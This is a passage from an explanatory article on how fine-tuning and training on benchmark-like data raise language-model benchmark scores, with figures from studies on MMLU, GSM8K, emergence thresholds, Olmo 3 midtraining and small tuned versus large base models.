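They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report including instruction data in pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmarks. They tested every model on GSM8K and on MMLU, the exam questions of Hendrycks and colleagues, and fitted

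accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for three passes. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems (200 million tokens). After this training, the newer models' lead was 0.5 points on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models, some of which had scored at chance before it, gained a great deal, while the newer ones gained little.

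The researchers also produced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models for one pass. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Training both groups again reduced each difference to 0.6 points.

On MMLU, the newer models' advantage was mostly skill at multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by rank classification, without listing the options in the prompt. Older and newer models differed by about a point at most under that scoring, but the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag when the prompt listed the options. Hiding the options on MMLU cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models evidently did not know more than older models trained with the same compute. This strongly supports the unequal-testing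 explanation, and because the comparison covers only base models, differences in official tuning can't account for the result.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Three passes over 200 million tokens of maths is more training than FLAN's tuning provided in all subjects combined. The older models caught up, but they may have learned to solve such problems during that training rather than before it. Their catching up still shows that the newer models' pretraining had not prepared them to benefit more from the maths training.

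The comparison also changes the ranking of model families. Before the extra training, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU regardless of size, while the Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 at every level of compute. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much the best scores at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. With equal training, the improvement was about one-sixth as large. They found similar patterns in another 36 models that developers had already tuned as assistants.

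### Where an ability first appears

On some tests, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, then improve quickly. Researchers call this pattern emergence. If tuning is equivalent to some increase in size, tuned models should start improving at a smaller scale.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on practice questions let smaller models beat chance on MMLU. Without this training, older models started to beat chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice questions, they started to beat it at 5.6 × 10²⁰, close to the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. In this narrow sense, the practice was worth a 23-fold increase in compute. It also made the start of improvement less sudden. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of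 the variation in scores before the training and 95 percent after it.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the same shift in more detail. They took checkpoints, copies saved during pretraining, from OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured each one's progress by its loss L, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They described the score on a test as

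score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the starting level, A is how steeply the score rises and E is the loss at which it begins to rise. Fine-tuning on the task moved E towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike, both before and after fine-tuning. Tuning did not let a small model escape the effect of weak pretraining.

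The shift was regular enough to use for forecasting. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data D and fitted E = k × (log D)^α + C, where E is the point at which scores begin to rise. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt to predict where few-shot scores would begin to rise, using only models that still scored near chance when prompted. On the four tests they tried, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) per token of the true point. In some cases it worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point.

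A few-shot score at chance is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks any ability on a task, since Snell and colleagues often saw an effect from training on a few hundred examples. With so few examples, training is more likely to be eliciting an ability the model already has than teaching it the task. With more data, training may increasingly teach the task itself, and the curve has no visible break to mark the change.

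### Small tuned and large base models in 2025

The base models in developers' recent reports have already had much of the training on instructions and answered questions that GPT-3 lacked. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a second stage of pretraining, called midtraining, in which the Allen Institute for AI trained its models on 100 billion tokens of selected text, maths and coding problems, questions with answers, instructions and written-out reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers.

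Midtraining allows a good modern version of the original comparison, because the same group tested both sizes of Olmo 3 in the same way before and after it. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of what the 7-billion-parameter model had already processed.

| Test | 7B before midtraining | 7B after midtraining | 32B before midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of three tests | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
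| Competition maths alone | 12.2 | 41.4 | 26.7 |
| Programming, average | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.3 | 66.9 | 71.7 |
| Written answers, mostly facts and reading | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 |

The small model beats one more than four times its size in maths and, narrowly, in programming, but trails it on exam questions and written answers. By the conversion used for InstructGPT, its gain on MMLU is about what doubling the model's size would give. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately filled the midtraining data with maths and code, so they were aiming for this uneven result. The result also doesn't show that the model already had the maths ability before midtraining, since 100 billion tokens could teach much of it.

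Comparisons with fully tuned models are less direct because different groups ran the tests. The next table compares small tuned models with larger base models from the same family. For Qwen2.5, the base scores come from the Qwen3 report and the tuned scores from Ettinger and colleagues. For Qwen3, the tuned scores come from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which gives results for direct answers and for answers after long written reasoning. The Llama scores come from Munjal and colleagues, who counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right.

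| Family and sizes | Test | Small base | Small tuned | Large base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B | MMLU | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B | GPQA (hard science questions) | 48.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B | MATH (competition maths) | 57.7 | 80.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | MMLU-Redux (corrected exam questions) | 81.2 | 84.1 direct, 89.5 with reasoning | 87.4 |
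| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | GPQA | 43.9 | 54.8 direct, 65.8 with reasoning | 47.5 |
| Llama 3, 3B and 70B | MATH-500 | 29.0 | 67.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3, 3B and 70B | GSM8K, 8 examples | 73.9 | 81.3 | 95.4 |

The Qwen2.5 rows show the same pattern as Olmo 3. The tuned 32-billion-parameter model scores 18 points higher in maths than a base model more than twice its size, but slightly lower on exam questions. Differences in testing probably don't explain the maths lead. The base models had four worked examples in their prompts, and when Ettinger and colleagues tested the untuned 32-billion-parameter model, they got 56.7, within a point of Qwen's own figure. On GPQA, the larger base model scores below the smaller one, so the gain from tuning can't be meaningfully converted into an increase in model size.

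With long reasoning, a small tuned Qwen3 model beats a much larger Qwen3 base model on exam questions, even though the test mainly measures knowledge. When the small model answers directly, it still scores lower than the large one. The small model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, and the large one uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. Both trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, so the large model took about seven times as much compute to train. Tuning has either taught the small model to use more computation on each answer or made it more likely to do so, and that extra computation is needed for every question a user asks.

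Qwen also used larger models to tune the smaller Qwen3 models, training them to imitate the token probabilities of stronger tuned models. This took a tenth of the computing time of the full tuning process and raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Some of the smaller models' gains may therefore come from knowledge that a larger model acquired in pretraining. The smallest InstructGPT got similar but less direct help from its reward model.

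The Llama result on MATH-500 looks the most impressive, but tuning probably doesn't account for all of it. The tuned 3-billion-parameter model beat a base model over 20 times its size, under a sampling method that favoured base models. It also beat the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 59.8, so the small and large models most likely differ in more than size, perhaps because the small one is a later release. On the medical calculations in the same study, the large base model did better, scoring 51.7 percent to the small tuned model's 28.9.

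OpenAI's original claim was about following instructions, but developers no longer compare tuned and base models on that skill. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit rules, the tuned Qwen2.5 model scored 81.9 and the Qwen3 model scored 86.5 with reasoning. Neither Qwen nor the Olmo group included IFEval in its tests of base models, presumably because nobody expects base models to do well on it without help.

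Small tuned models can therefore still beat larger untuned ones, but on different skills. In 2022, raters preferred the small tuned model's answers, though it did worse on reading and arithmetic. In 2025, the advantage is clearest in maths, where developers now concentrate their training. Small models still gain little from tuning on questions of fact unless they reason before answering.

### Reading a jump in scores

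In 2024, newer base models scored 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones with the same pretraining compute. Giving all the models the same maths training removed nearly all of this difference. This suggests that the newer models did better mostly because they had already seen this kind of problem, rather than because developers had found a much better way to pretrain.

The two kinds of jump call for different forecasts. Gains from better pretraining should appear across many tests and remain when the models being compared are equally prepared. Gains from better access to existing abilities are largely used up once developers have collected them, so extending a trend line through them will overestimate later progress. Further practice, for example, did little for the newer models. A base model's low score can also lead to an underestimate, because a cheap technique found later could raise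 it without any new pretraining. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that people who test models for dangerous abilities use the best prompting and tuning available and leave a margin for techniques not yet found. They add that far more people can afford to tune a model than to pretrain one, so rules that apply only to large training runs would miss these gains.

A jump in access still matters. Once tuning made GPT-3 answer requests directly, people who knew nothing about prompts could use it, and what they could do with a language model changed abruptly even though its pretraining had not. Work by Snell and colleagues suggests that researchers can predict some such changes by fine-tuning today's weaker models and observing where the scores begin to rise.
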